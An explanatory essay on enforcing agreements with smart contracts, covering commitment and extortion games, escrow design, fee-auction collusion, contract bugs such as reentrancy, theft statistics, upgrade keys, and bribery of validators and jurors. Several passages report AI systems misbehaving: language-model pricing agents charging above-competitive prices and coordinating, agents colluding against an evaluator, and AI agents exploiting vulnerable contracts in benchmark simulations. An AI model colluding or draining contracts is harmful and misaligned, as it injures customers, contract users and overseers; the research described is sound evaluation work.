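Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, model a contract as a cut in the game tree, the diagram of every way a game can unfold. A contract lets a player remove some of its own future moves, but the player must keep at least one wherever it has to choose. In the coin game, A chooses once, between two moves, so it has three possible contracts: remove nothing, remove "accept" or remove "destroy". Choosing a contract becomes a new first move, and the players solve the enlarged game by reasoning backwards from the end, which leads A to remove "accept".

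If only A can deploy a contract, the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which A commits first and D responds. If D can deploy a contract after A, the result is a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, in which A commits to a reply to each thing D might do. A's contract can destroy the property even if D deploys a contract that never gives up the coin, so D does better to pay.

It quickly becomes hard to work out what will happen as the number of choices and contracts grows. If A had 20 separate choices between two moves and could restrict each in three ways, it would have about 3.5 billion possible contracts. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach prove that finding the equilibrium is PSPACE-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Nobody knows a fast method for such problems. There is a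 fast method if the players can see every move and only two of them can deploy contracts, a case that covers many simple sales.

### Two escrows under threat

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game resilient if side contracts don't change its equilibrium payoffs, regardless of the order in which players deploy the contracts. In *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023), they compare two published escrows with much the same purpose.

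The fingerprint escrow is for digital goods. Suppose D has already written a study that is worth 14 units to B, and sells it for 10. In a slightly simplified version, the sale works like this:

1. D publishes a digital fingerprint of the study and deposits 3 units.
2. B sends the contract the price of 10 and a deposit of 3.
3. D submits either the study or a false file.
4. B accepts or disputes the delivery. If B accepts, D receives the price and both get their deposits back. If B disputes it, the contract checks the file against the fingerprint and keeps the deposit of whichever side is in the wrong. The price goes to D if the file is genuine and back to B if it is false.

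| | B accepts | B disputes |
|---|---|---|
| D submits the study | B gains 4, D gains 10 | B gains 1, D gains 10 |
| D submits a false file | B loses 10, D gains 10 | B gains 0, D loses 3 |

Without side contracts, B accepts a genuine study and disputes a false file, so D submits the study. But if D can commit first, it can deploy a contract that submits a false file unless B binds itself to dispute whatever it receives. B gains 1 if it complies and nothing if it refuses, so it complies. It then receives the study it wanted, disputes it, and loses its deposit.

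D gains nothing from this attack, so the attack depends on Landis and Schwartzbach's assumption that a player with two equally good options picks the one that is worse for the others. In this simplified version, the deposit must also be smaller than B's gain from the trade, which is 4 units here. In the full version, the seller can also submit garbage, and the attack works with any deposit. A seller that cares only about money could use the same power to demand another 3 units for the study, which B would pay rather than gain nothing.

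The oracle escrow is resilient. B pays the price into escrow, and D delivers the study outside the blockchain. If B disputes the delivery, it has to post a deposit. D can then give in, or post its own deposit and let an oracle decide who gets the price. Suppose the oracle is right 90 percent of the time and each deposit is 10 units.

If B disputed a genuine study on D's orders and D contested the claim, B would lose 4 units on average. If D instead carried out its threat to send nothing, B could dispute that and lose at most 2 on average, so B does better to ignore the threat. D also has no reason to make the threat, because the oracle sometimes wrongly rules for B, and a forced dispute would therefore reduce D's average gain from 10 to 8.

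Both escrows are safe if only one side can deploy a side contract. Landis and Schwartzbach also prove that a game that is resilient when several players can commit is still resilient when fewer can. A designer therefore needs to check only the case where every player can commit, though that case is the hardest to analyse.

### Users against validators

Side contracts can also help competitors collude. On many blockchains, users bid for space in the next block, and the highest bidders pay the validator what they bid. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) shows how one user can organise the others to pay almost nothing. Suppose three users compete for two places in a block, and each knows what a place is worth to the others. The table shows their average gains, counting tiny bids as zero.

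| | Value of a place | Ordinary auction | User 3 commits first | User 1 commits first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| User 2 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| User 3 | 14 | 8 | 14 | 7 |
| Validator | – | 12 | 0 | 0 |

In the ordinary auction, users 2 and 3 each bid just over 6, which is more than user 1 will pay. If user 3 commits first, its contract reserves one place for user 3 and gives users 1 and 2 an even chance of the other, provided that they too commit to bidding almost nothing. If either refuses, user 3 bids just over 6 as before. User 2 accepts because an even chance of a free place is worth 5 to it. All three users gain at the validator's expense.

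User 1's contract is more coercive. User 1 uses it to threaten a bid of just over 10 for a place it values at only 6. User 3 would then have to pay more than 10 for its own place, so it accepts the lottery even though it did better in the ordinary auction.

The attack requires that users value places similarly, that they know roughly how much the others value them, and that the block isn't too crowded. If valuations are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the attack almost always works as long as transactions outnumber places by less than 53 percent. The leading user can win over a few users with very high valuations by promising them free places. The attack also works under Ethereum's fee rules, although users must still pay a base fee that the validator does not receive. These results are theoretical, but they matter for enforcement because fees help pay the validators who run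 everyone's contracts.

### The race to commit first

D can protect its coin by committing before A does. If D's contract binds it to keep the coin whatever happens, A's threat would gain A nothing and cost it 100 units. In Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach's model, committing first is never a disadvantage, because a player can always deploy an empty contract. Every agent therefore has a reason to try to commit first. Landis and Schwartzbach assume that the blockchain puts contracts in a random order, but an agent might get ahead by using a faster connection or bribing validators.

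Committing to refuse a threat works only if the commitment comes early enough. Landis and Schwartzbach point out that users could defeat the auction attack by binding themselves not to comply, but only if they did so before the attacker commits. A third party can sometimes protect a victim by committing to make a threat backfire, but it must also commit before the attacker does.

One possible remedy is to make everyone submit sealed contracts at the same moment. In the coin game, the choices would then be:

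| | D stays flexible | D commits to keeping the coin |
|---|---|---|
| A makes no threat | A gains 0, D gains 1 | A gains 0, D gains 1 |
| A commits to its threat | A gains 1, D gains 0 | Each loses 100 |

If D commits to refusing threats, it gains nothing when A makes no threat and loses 100 when A makes one. A cautious D therefore doesn't commit, and A's threat succeeds. If D does commit and A didn't expect it, the contracts destroy the property, although neither side wanted that. Sealed contracts end the race, but they don't stop the extortion unless D is already known for refusing threats.

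Commitments that depend on the other side's commitments can prevent a conflict or cause one. Landis and Schwartzbach illustrate this with the sealed letters in which British prime ministers tell submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Suppose both sides could read each other's orders and make their own orders conditional on what they read. If Britain committed first, it could promise to order no retaliation if its enemy did the same, and to attack otherwise. The enemy would comply, and both sides could withdraw their submarines. But an enemy that committed first could threaten to strike if Britain's letter ordered retaliation, leaving Britain defenceless.

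A contract that accepted only harmless rules, such as Gudmundsson and Hougaard's matching rule, would exclude threats of this kind. But agents could still make threats through another contract.

### Cartels enforced by code

Two sellers setting prices can face the same Prisoner's Dilemma in which commitments helped agents cooperate. A seller cooperates by keeping its price high, and gains 1 unit by cutting it, whatever the other seller does. If each seller puts down a deposit of more than 1 unit that it forfeits by cutting its price, both keep their prices high and their customers pay more.

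Punishment is costly in an ordinary cartel because members usually have to answer a price cut with cuts of their own, which reduces their profits too. They may also be unable to tell whether their sales fell because another member secretly cut its price or because customers are buying less. A shared record of sales could help them find out. Cong and He (2019) argue in *Blockchain Disruption and Smart Contracts* that smart contracts can benefit customers by helping new firms compete, but that the information shared to keep a blockchain's record may encourage collusion.

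The legal scholar Thibault Schrepel discusses the same danger in *Collusion by Blockchain and Smart Contracts* (2019). A blockchain can let colluders watch one another while making it harder for the authorities to see what their payments are for. A smart contract can also expel a member that breaks the agreement. But it cannot fine a competitor that never signed it, and it may not detect a discount that a member gives outside the blockchain.

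Researchers have mostly studied AI sellers without such contracts. Several studies have found that language models charge above competitive prices, and one from 2025 found that they coordinate in auctions. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested whether the agents punish a seller that cheats. They copied a simulated market while it was running, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price, and compared its rival's behaviour in the copy and the original. They counted the rival's response as punishment if it was stronger than that of a seller maximising only its current profit, and if the cut was unprofitable for the seller that made it.

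Only one of the nine models prompted to set prices punished a price cut. The researchers also trained a small model by reinforcement learning against different rivals, then paired it with copies of itself. The table shows one run of each kind, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

| Trained against | Price level | Response to a 10% price cut |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | 0.06 | None |
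| A rival that copied its last price | 1.17 | None |
| A rival that undercut it | 1.16 | Matched the cut in full |

The agents in the last two rows earned equal profits, but only those trained against an undercutting rival could enforce their high prices. Even they did so in four of nine runs, and small price cuts were still profitable. None learned to start the costly price war that would have deterred the undercutting rival, although it would have been profitable overall. High prices are therefore weak evidence that AI sellers punish one another. The results also suggest that contracts could make AI cartels more stable by supplying a punishment that the agents rarely learn to carry out themselves.

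Buyers can collude too. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which purchasing agents agree never to pay suppliers more than a set amount. A company using such an agent could face an antitrust investigation and a dispute with its AI vendor over who should have prevented the agreement.

The form of the legal penalty also matters. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) draws on a model by the economist Joseph Harrington in which a fixed fine does not change the price a cartel eventually settles on. In the same model, damages that grow with the overcharge lower that price, as does a higher chance of detection.

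### Agents against their evaluator

Agents can also collude against whoever checks their work, and contracts could make that collusion harder to break. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2017) considers a client who pays two cloud companies to do the same computation and compares their answers. If both give the same false answer, the client may not notice. Suppose each company earns 3 units, the computation costs 1, and each deposits 5. If only one answers falsely, it loses its pay, and its deposit goes to the other. The table shows what a company gains.

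| | Other company answers truthfully | Other company gives the agreed false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answers truthfully | 2 | 7 |
| Gives the agreed false answer | −5 | 3 |

Each company does better to tell the truth, whatever the other does. But the two can use programmable enforcement to collude, by secretly signing a contract that takes another 5 units from a company that breaks their agreement and pays them to its partner. Breaking the agreement then earns 7 − 5 = 2, less than the 3 from keeping it.

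Dong and colleagues counter it with a third contract, in which the client promises immunity and a reward to one company that reports the plot. Competition authorities make a similar offer to cartel members who confess. The informer still gives the agreed false answer, so the secret contract does not fine it. Each company expects the other to inform on it, so neither proposes a plot. Dong and colleagues prove that honesty is then the only equilibrium, assuming that the companies are rational and a trusted third party can settle disputes. When they tested their contracts on Ethereum, each cost less than a dollar to run.

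However, the conspirators' secret contract could also include a fine for informing. If they could find out who had informed, the client would have to offer a reward large enough to cover that fine.

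## What happens when the enforcing code has a bug?

A bug in an enforcement contract causes the same error wherever the code runs. Human punishers make mistakes too, but if A fines the wrong agent, one agent loses 4 units and can complain before A does it again.

Suppose 1,000 four-agent groups each hold 30 units in deposits. If every group has its own treasurer, and each treasurer has a 1 percent chance of losing the money each year, about 10 groups lose their deposits a year. If all the groups instead use copies of one contract, with a 1 percent chance each year that someone finds a fatal bug, the average loss is the same. But in 99 years out of 100 nobody loses anything, and in the remaining year all 1,000 groups can lose everything. Often nobody can reverse the loss, and whoever finds the bug can collect 30,000 units. Larger deposits deter defectors better, but they also give attackers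 more reason to look for a bug.

### An escrow that pays too early

Suppose A, B, C and D have each deposited 7.5 units, and the contract returns a deposit in three steps:

1. It looks up how much the agent has deposited.
2. It sends the agent that amount.
3. It changes the agent's recorded deposit to zero.

On blockchains like Ethereum, an account can be a program that runs when it receives money. D's program responds to the payment by requesting D's deposit again. The contract has not yet reached step 3, so it still records D's deposit as 7.5 units and pays a second time.

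| | Recorded deposit of D | Money left in the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Before D asks | 7.5 | 30 |
| After one payment | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| After two payments | 7.5 | 15 |
| After three payments | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| After four payments | 7.5 | 0 |

The contract sets D's deposit to zero only after this. D has gained 22.5 units, and the other three have lost their deposits although they kept the agreement. If D also defected, it keeps the 6 units it gained from that. Swapping steps 2 and 3 fixes the bug, because D's deposit is then already zero when D makes its second request. In 2016, an attacker used this kind of flaw, called reentrancy, to drain The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum. Most of Ethereum's users later agreed to reverse the theft.

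### How much do bugs cost?

Most of the largest thefts involve stolen keys rather than bugs. A key is the secret code that authorises an account's transactions, so whoever has it can move the account's money. In *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*, Beyer (2026) analysed 218 thefts between January 2022 and March 2026. The table groups his figures by cause. "Faulty access control" means the code lets the wrong account use a powerful function.

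| Cause | Thefts | Loss | Share of all losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen keys, deceived staff, compromised suppliers, captured votes | 69 | $3.85 billion | 49.6% |
| Faulty access control | 30 | $0.99 billion | 12.8% |
| Other flaws, including prices that attackers could manipulate | 112 | $2.88 billion | 37.1% |

The share in the top row is probably too low. Beyer describes the $624 million Ronin theft of 2022 as a theft of validators' keys, but he can't have counted it in that row, because the row's losses for 2022 total only $502 million. Moving Ronin there would raise the row's share to about 58 percent.

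In 2025, thieves took $2.36 billion, 70.8 percent of it through the causes in the top row. One theft, from the exchange Bybit, accounts for $1.44 billion of that, and without it the top row's share falls to about a quarter. Beyer doesn't give separate yearly figures for access control.

Security companies' figures for the first half of 2026 show the same split between large and frequent thefts. According to CryptoPotato's *Crypto Hacks Drain $1.1B in First Half of 2026*, the firm Blockaid counted 212 incidents. Nearly four fifths were attacks on code, but misused keys accounted for about $790 million of the $1.1 billion lost. Another firm, CertiK, counted 204 incidents involving code flaws, with losses of $151.6 million. Companies count differently, and The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* lists two lower totals for the same six months, $972 million and $935 million.

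Many of these victims were exchanges or lending services, so the figures provide little direct evidence about contracts that punish defectors. A contract that gives nobody a special key cannot lose its deposits through a stolen key, but it can still have bugs. Protos' *Crypto hackers snatch over $1B in 68 incidents this year* (2026) cites an estimate that attacks on financial contracts take 3.37 percent of the money in them each year, not counting phishing or failed exchanges. At that rate, an agent with 168 deposits of 7.5 units locked up at once would lose about 42 units a year on average, on top of the 63 units it pays in interest.

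### Punishing accidents

Enforcement software can also take money from honest participants when it works as designed. In February 2021, Ethereum slashed 75 validators run by the company Staked after a technical error made them sign conflicting messages. In April 2023, it slashed 11 validators that RockLogic ran for the staking service Lido, because the same keys were active on two systems at once. Each of these immediately lost 1 ether out of a stake of 32.

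The validators had broken the rule, but nobody had tried to attack the blockchain, so their punishment was wrongful only if intent should matter. The code could not consider intent, because two conflicting signatures look the same whether they come from a thief or a careless technician. A human judge could have asked what happened. Ethereum's penalty also grows when many validators offend together, so a bug in widely used validator software could bring heavy penalties on people whose only mistake was installing it.

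### AI agents that rob contracts

Bugs in contracts are more dangerous if a machine can find them cheaply. In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published a test of this, done in a project with the AI company Anthropic. They collected 405 contracts that attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025, and recreated the blockchain as it stood before each theft. In this simulation, an AI agent had an hour to find the flaw and write a program that took the money. With up to eight attempts per contract, ten models together successfully exploited 207 contracts, or 51 percent.

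The models might have read about some of these thefts during training, but Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together solved 19 of 34 more recent cases. Xiao and colleagues also tested Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on simulated copies of 2,849 contracts in current use with no known flaws. Both models found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 cost $1.22 per contract, or $1,738 per flaw, which left an average profit of $109 per flaw.

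At those prices, nobody would search for a flaw in a single escrow that holds 30 dollars. But 1,000 escrows with the same code together hold 30,000 dollars, and an attacker needs to search only one of them. Xiao and colleagues found that the amount an attacker took depended mainly on how much money the contract held, and they found no meaningful link with the complexity of the code.

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes another test, built with the investment firm Paradigm. It asks agents to find, repair or exploit 117 serious flaws taken from 40 audits (expert reviews of a contract's code). GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0 percent on exploitation, compared with 33.3 percent for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, the best scores were only 45.6 percent for finding flaws and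 41.5 percent for repairing them. OpenAI gives no cost per attempt and acknowledges that widely used contracts may be harder to exploit. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed the flaws and concluded that at least four labelled serious could not be exploited in practice.

Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) got a very different result in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*. They used 22 thefts from after mid-February 2026, too late to be in any model's training data. The best agent identified 13 of the 20 flaws they could grade it on. But when five agents each had six hours per contract to carry out the theft, all 110 attempts failed.

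Two months later, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had stolen a simulated $35 million from the contracts in an updated version of the 2025 test, succeeding against all 12. One case was called truebit, apparently after the project that plants errors to keep its verifiers alert.

Mythos was a newer model, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the older Opus 4.5 had already solved 13 of 20 recent cases in the 2025 test. The conditions also differed. Anthropic's agents had eight attempts, and in the 2025 test they started with a million units of the blockchain's currency, whereas Peng and colleagues' agents had to obtain the tokens they needed for an attack. Both groups also have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells AI models and Zhou works at BlockSec, which sells blockchain security.

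### Is repair keeping up?

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared attack and repair on contracts from 541 real thefts. Agents looking for a flaw received only the contract's address and its place in the blockchain's history. Agents attempting a theft also learned which function was faulty and how, and agents attempting a repair could study the original attack as well. The theft score was the average share of the original thief's profit that the agent obtained, capped at 100 percent. A repair counted only if it stopped the attack without blocking ordinary users.

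| Model | Finding the flaw | Exploiting it | Repairing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 37.5% ($1.30) | 43.7% ($2.39) | 23.4% ($2.31) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.8% ($0.59) | 42.3% ($4.45) | 21.3% ($4.92) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.6% ($0.05) | 36.6% ($0.37) | 7.4% ($0.59) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.2% ($1.77) | 20.2% ($14.92) | 1.1% ($21.86) |

The amounts in brackets are average costs per case. Gemini's repairs stopped 98.9 percent of the attacks, but nearly all of the repairs also locked out ordinary users. An escrow repaired that way would be safe from thieves but would also prevent its members from withdrawing their deposits.

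Defenders can scan for flaws before any money is in the contract, and a scan costs them as little as it costs an attacker. But they have to find every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one. The best detection rate that Peng and colleagues measured on the EVMbench flaws was 47.5 percent. If a contract had three flaws and a scan had that chance of finding each, a defender would find all three only 11 percent of the time, while an attacker with the same tool would find at least one 86 percent of the time. More scans help if they don't keep missing the same flaws.

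Attackers also gain an advantage over time if the contract can't change. A contract that passes every scan on the day of its release may hold money for years while AI models get better at finding bugs. Protos reports that many people blame AI for a recent rise in thefts, especially from smaller and older contracts, but notes that better monitoring may just be detecting more thefts.

### What the remedies cost

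Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. For the escrow above, the property could be that no agent ever withdraws more than it deposited, and trying to prove it would expose the bug. But someone has to think of the property first, and proving this one would not show that agents can always get their deposits back. *Neuroforger* (2026) uses a language model to look for violations before release, but the user still has to write the specification.

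An audit doesn't require a formal specification, but it covers only the version of the code and the parts of the system that the auditors agree to examine. Of the 218 thefts in Beyer's data, 105 hit projects that had already had a public audit. In nine of the twelve largest of those 105 cases, the cause lay outside what an audit normally covers. Nobody knows how many thefts audits have prevented, so these figures don't show that audits are useless. Beyer works for an auditing firm, Oak Security.

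A bug bounty pays people who report a flaw instead of exploiting it. Suppose someone finds a flaw that would let them steal 30,000 units, and expects a 50 percent chance of keeping them. A finder who cares only about money will report the flaw only if the bounty is more than 15,000. An honest finder needs much less, but the contract's owners don't know which kind will find the flaw first. Both kinds turned up in the experiment on contracts in current use. An anonymous volunteer rescued the money that one flaw had put at risk. Four days after the AI agent found the other flaw, a thief used it to take about $1,000.

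Insurance spreads the loss, but it works badly when all the losses come at once. An insurer of the 1,000 groups with separate treasurers would expect to pay 300 units a year, and a reserve of 600 would be enough in more than 99 percent of years. To insure the 1,000 groups that share a contract, it would need a reserve of 30,000. Holding that reserve at 5 percent interest would cost 1,500 units a year, five times the average loss. An insurer could reduce the reserve it needs per group by covering many contracts with unrelated code.

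Delays and spending caps limit the damage instead. If the shared system releases at most 1,500 units a day, a thief gets 1,500 on the first day instead of 30,000. But if all the groups finish their work at the same time, the last one waits 20 days for its deposits. Holding every withdrawal for an extra week would also force the agent that does a job every hour to lock up another 1,260 units. Both measures mainly delay the theft, which helps only if somebody is watching and can stop it.

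### The return of a trusted enforcer

The power to fix a contract's code usually comes from an upgrade key, which lets its holder replace the code without moving the contract's money. Without a key, a bug may be impossible to repair. Only 153 of the 541 cases in *CyberChainBench* involved contracts with replaceable code.

The holder of an upgrade key can correct the escrow by swapping steps 2 and 3. But the holder can also install a program that pays the holder all 30 units or returns D's deposit after D has defected. The agents then depend on the holder to be honest and protect the key. At the exchange Bybit, several people had to approve each change, and attackers tricked them into approving a disguised upgrade of the contract that held the exchange's reserves. An audit had covered the contract but not the screens the signers used to approve the change.

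Attackers took $285 million from the exchange Drift in April 2026 without exploiting a bug in its code. Xakep's *DeFi-проекты потеряли $1,3 млрд из-за взломов в 2026 году* (2026) describes how they posed as a trading firm for months, met the developers in person and obtained signed approvals from the council that controlled the system. They used the approvals to add a worthless token whose price source they controlled, then withdrew real money against it. Auditors noticed the mechanism in 2024 but rated the risk as minor because only an administrator could use it.

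Dividing the power among several keys makes theft harder. If a thief has an independent 10 percent chance of stealing each of five keys, it gets at least two about 8 percent of the time and at least three less than 1 percent of the time. According to Yellow's *Web3's Security Crisis In 2026*, Drift required only two of five keys. But the thefts may not be independent, because one convincing lie can fool several signers, as happened at Bybit.

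Yellow reports that Drift also had no delay on administrative changes. If an upgrade takes effect only after a week, agents can inspect it and withdraw their deposits if they object. But attackers can use that week to read a genuine repair, work out which bug it fixes and exploit the bug before the repair takes effect. D could also use the delay to withdraw a deposit it was about to lose, so the contract must lock disputed deposits.

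An upgrade key also brings back the decision that automatic enforcement was supposed to remove. If a bug releases D's deposit, someone has to notice the error, write a fix and perhaps face D's anger for taking the money back. A key holder who does this without pay is in the same position as A when it paid to fine D.

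## How can the validators who run the code be bribed?

A defector can keep its deposit by bribing validators, even if the contract has no bugs and the proof of defection is valid. When A sends proof that D defected, the contract takes D's deposit only after a validator puts the proof in a block. The penalty then lasts only if later validators build on that block rather than a rival one. D can therefore pay validators to leave the proof out or to build on a rival block.

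### From rented miners to bribing contracts

The majority attacks that Budish analysed require a great deal of computing power, which is expensive to buy. Bonneau (2016), in *Why Buy When You Can Rent?*, pointed out that paying existing miners for a short time is cheaper. For example, the attacker can leave coins on its own branch of the record for any miner who extends it.

Many bribes require trust, because whichever of the briber and the miner goes first may be cheated by the other. A smart contract solves this problem for them as escrow does for buyers and sellers. CoinDesk's *Could Smart Contract-Based Bribes Threaten Bitcoin Mining Pools?* (2017) reported on an early proposal in which contracts would pay miners to sabotage their own pools.

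*Smart Contracts and Bribes* (2018), by Patrick McCorry, Alexander Hicks and Sarah Meiklejohn on Bentham's Gaze, went further by outlining a contract that pays miners to rewrite recent history. The briber deposits money and specifies the new version of the record. When a miner produces a block in that version, the contract checks that the block is in the right place and that other contracts are in the state the briber wanted, then pays the miner, so neither side has to trust the other. Another contract pays miners in ether, Ethereum's currency, for producing empty Bitcoin blocks, which would record no penalties. Checking that a Bitcoin block was empty cost about 50 cents. *Pay To Win* (2021) extended trustless bribery to attacks that span several blockchains.

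### Waiting out the deadline

Suppose the contract returns D's deposit of 7.5 units after one day unless someone proves that D defected. A sends the proof and offers a fee of 0.02 units to the validator that includes it, while ordinary transactions pay 0.01. D offers a fee of 1.1 units for a transaction that withdraws the deposit after the day ends. Only one of the two transactions can take effect, because A's proof would leave D nothing to withdraw.

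A validator that includes A's proof earns an extra 0.01 units now. If it leaves the proof out, it has a chance of creating the first block after the deadline, which would earn it an extra 1.09. For a validator that creates 1 percent of all blocks, this chance is worth about 0.011 units on average, so waiting is slightly better. Larger validators gain more by waiting. If every validator creates at least 1 percent of blocks and reasons this way, all of them leave the proof out, and D recovers 7.5 units for a bribe of 1.1.

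Tejaswi Nadahalli, Majid Khabbazian and Roger Wattenhofer called this timelocked bribing in a paper published in 2021. If λ is the smallest validator's share of blocks, a the fee that A offers and f the ordinary fee, the bribe works when

bribe > (a − f)/λ + f.

*MAD-HTLC* (Tsabary, Yechieli and colleagues, 2020) proved this for miners who all think ahead to the deadline. Extending the deadline doesn't help A, because its length doesn't appear in the formula. D doesn't need a special contract either, because the bribe is an ordinary transaction fee. Tsabary and colleagues changed the standard Bitcoin software to accept such bribes with only 150 lines of code.

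People already rely on penalties with deadlines. In a payment channel on Bitcoin's Lightning Network, two parties lock up money and pay each other privately by signing updated balances. If one tries to close the channel with an outdated balance, the other has a limited time to submit a penalty transaction that takes all the money. In *Suborn Channels*, Avarikioti and Thyfronitis Litos (2022) proved that these channels are vulnerable to timelocked bribes. Tsabary and colleagues found a channel in which a bribe of about $2 could have won more than $25,000.

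### How many validators think ahead?

That estimate assumes that the smallest miner has 1 percent of Bitcoin's mining power and that every miner is willing to wait. One unwilling miner can stop the attack by including the penalty in a block. Nadahalli (2020), discussing the proposal on a mailing list in *MAD-HTLC*, called a miner weak if its share of mining power is smaller than the victim's fee divided by the bribe. With a fee of 0.01 and a bribe of 1, miners with less than 1 percent are weak. If even one miner is weak and the deadline is reasonably long, the victim wins.

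The deadline now matters because it gives such miners time to produce a block. Suppose miners with 2 percent of the mining power are myopic, meaning they always take the best fee available now. The chance that none of them creates a block before the deadline is about 5.6 percent over a day of 144 Bitcoin blocks, and about one in 700 million over a week. Other miners then have little reason to wait for a bribe that will probably never be paid. Avarikioti, Fuchsbauer and colleagues (2025), in *A Composable Game-Theoretic Framework for Blockchains*, calculated that with 2 percent myopic miners, a one-day deadline protects against any bribe below 36 times the victim's fee. D would pay at most 7.5 units to save its deposit, so a fee of 0.21 would keep A safe.

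The briber can try to threaten the other miners into leaving out the penalty. Avarikioti, Kędzior and colleagues (2024), in *Bribe & Fork*, propose paying the largest miner to lock up money that it recovers only if the penalty never enters the record. This miner then has a reason to reject any block that contains the penalty and build a rival block. Other miners who include the penalty could lose their whole block reward, which is worth far more than A's fee, so they leave it out.

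The paper estimates that such an attack could cost as little as 125 dollars, plus about 30,000 dollars in collateral that the miner gets back. Without the threat, if the smallest miner had 0.01 percent of the mining power, the bribe would have to be at least one bitcoin, more than ten times what an average Lightning channel holds. The estimated cost therefore depends heavily on how large the smallest miner is and how much it fears the largest.

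### Paying for every block

Timelocked bribing is cheap because D pays only once, for the block after the deadline. The attack becomes far more expensive if each validator wants payment for its own block. In *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*, Berger, Felten and colleagues (2025) study this case for optimistic rollups, where challengers have about a week to prove a result false. The defender must get N transactions into the record within T blocks. For each block, the defender offers the validator a payment, which the attacker sees and can match to keep the transaction out. Each side pays only for the blocks it wins.

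If the defender divides its budget D equally, it offers D/N each time. The attacker can afford to let N − 1 transactions through, so it must win the other T − N + 1 blocks at that price. It can therefore win if its budget A is large enough that

A ≥ D × (T − N + 1)/N.

No other way of dividing the defender's money raises this threshold. A week on Ethereum has about 50,000 blocks, and proving fraud on Arbitrum, a large rollup, may take 60 transactions. If the attacker could steal 10 billion dollars and would spend all of it on bribes, the defender needs

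10 billion × 60/49,941 ≈ 12 million dollars.

About 2 percent of the Ethereum validators who propose blocks use default software that ranks transactions by fee. To keep a transaction out of one of their blocks, the attacker has to fill the block with transactions that pay higher fees, which costs roughly 60 times the defender's offer. Allowing for this, Berger and colleagues estimate that the attack requires a budget of 5.6 million dollars.

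So the person proving the fraud has to outbid a thief on behalf of everyone who uses the rollup. This is costly punishment again, because each user would prefer that someone else pay the millions. But the problem nearly disappears for small contracts with a single penalty transaction (N = 1), where the attacker needs T times the defender's budget. Over a week, A could protect its proof from a bribe of up to 7.5 units by offering just over 0.00015 units.

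The two kinds of attack have opposite implications for how long deadlines should be, because validators are waiting for different things in each. Someone who runs only one of Ethereum's roughly 1.1 million validators has practically no chance of creating the block after the deadline, so a bribe offered only for that block is worth almost nothing to them. A company that runs hundreds of thousands of validators may prefer to wait for it. Long deadlines therefore protect a penalty well as long as many small validators take part and the briber can't afford to pay each of them separately.

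A briber can also use an escrow's deadline against the seller. Under ERC-8183, a client that received a good study could pay validators to keep the evaluator's approval out of blocks until the refund becomes available.

### A bribe that costs nothing

If the contract relies on a jury, D can bribe the jurors instead of the validators. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described a particularly cheap method, which he credited to Andrew Miller, in *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015). P is the reward for voting with the majority, and epsilon is any small amount.

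Suppose D is guilty, and a juror earns 1 unit for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. D deploys a contract that promises 1.1 units to every juror who votes "innocent", but only if the majority votes "guilty". The table shows what a juror earns.

| Juror's vote | Majority votes "guilty" | Majority votes "innocent" |
|---|---|---|
| "Guilty" | 1 | 0 |
| "Innocent", without the bribe | 0 | 1 |
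| "Innocent", with the bribe | 1.1 | 1 |

With the bribe, voting "innocent" pays better in both columns, except that a juror whose own vote breaks a tie earns 1 either way. If jurors care only about money, they all vote "innocent". D's side then has the majority, so the contract pays the jurors nothing and returns D's money.

The bribe works as insurance. A juror who expects an honest majority would normally lose by voting "innocent", but D has promised to cover the loss. To make the promise credible, D has to lock up only 2.2 units to save a deposit of 7.5, because on a jury of five at most two jurors can vote "innocent" and still be in the minority. If jurors also lost a stake of 1 unit for voting with the minority, D would have to promise each of them more than 2 units instead of more than 1.

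Jurors could make D pay by letting the honest side win narrowly. Three would vote "guilty" and earn 1 each, while the other two would vote "innocent" and earn 1.1 each. But every juror would rather earn 1.1, and if a third votes "innocent", D wins and pays nothing. Buterin considered several ways for voters to coordinate on such a split and found that they nearly worked but failed when each voter followed its own interest.

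The post *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* argues that even a simple vote may resist such bribes to some extent. For example, A can make the opposite offer, promising 1.1 units for each "guilty" vote if the majority finds D innocent. Jurors then earn more by voting with the minority, whichever side wins. If they can't coordinate, each votes "guilty" with probability one half. The verdict becomes a coin toss, and the losing side must also pay the jurors who supported it. A is better off than if it had done nothing, but the verdict no longer indicates whether D defected.

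Juries of language models can be bribed the same way if the people who run the models submit the votes. D can pay those people to report "innocent" without fooling any of the models.

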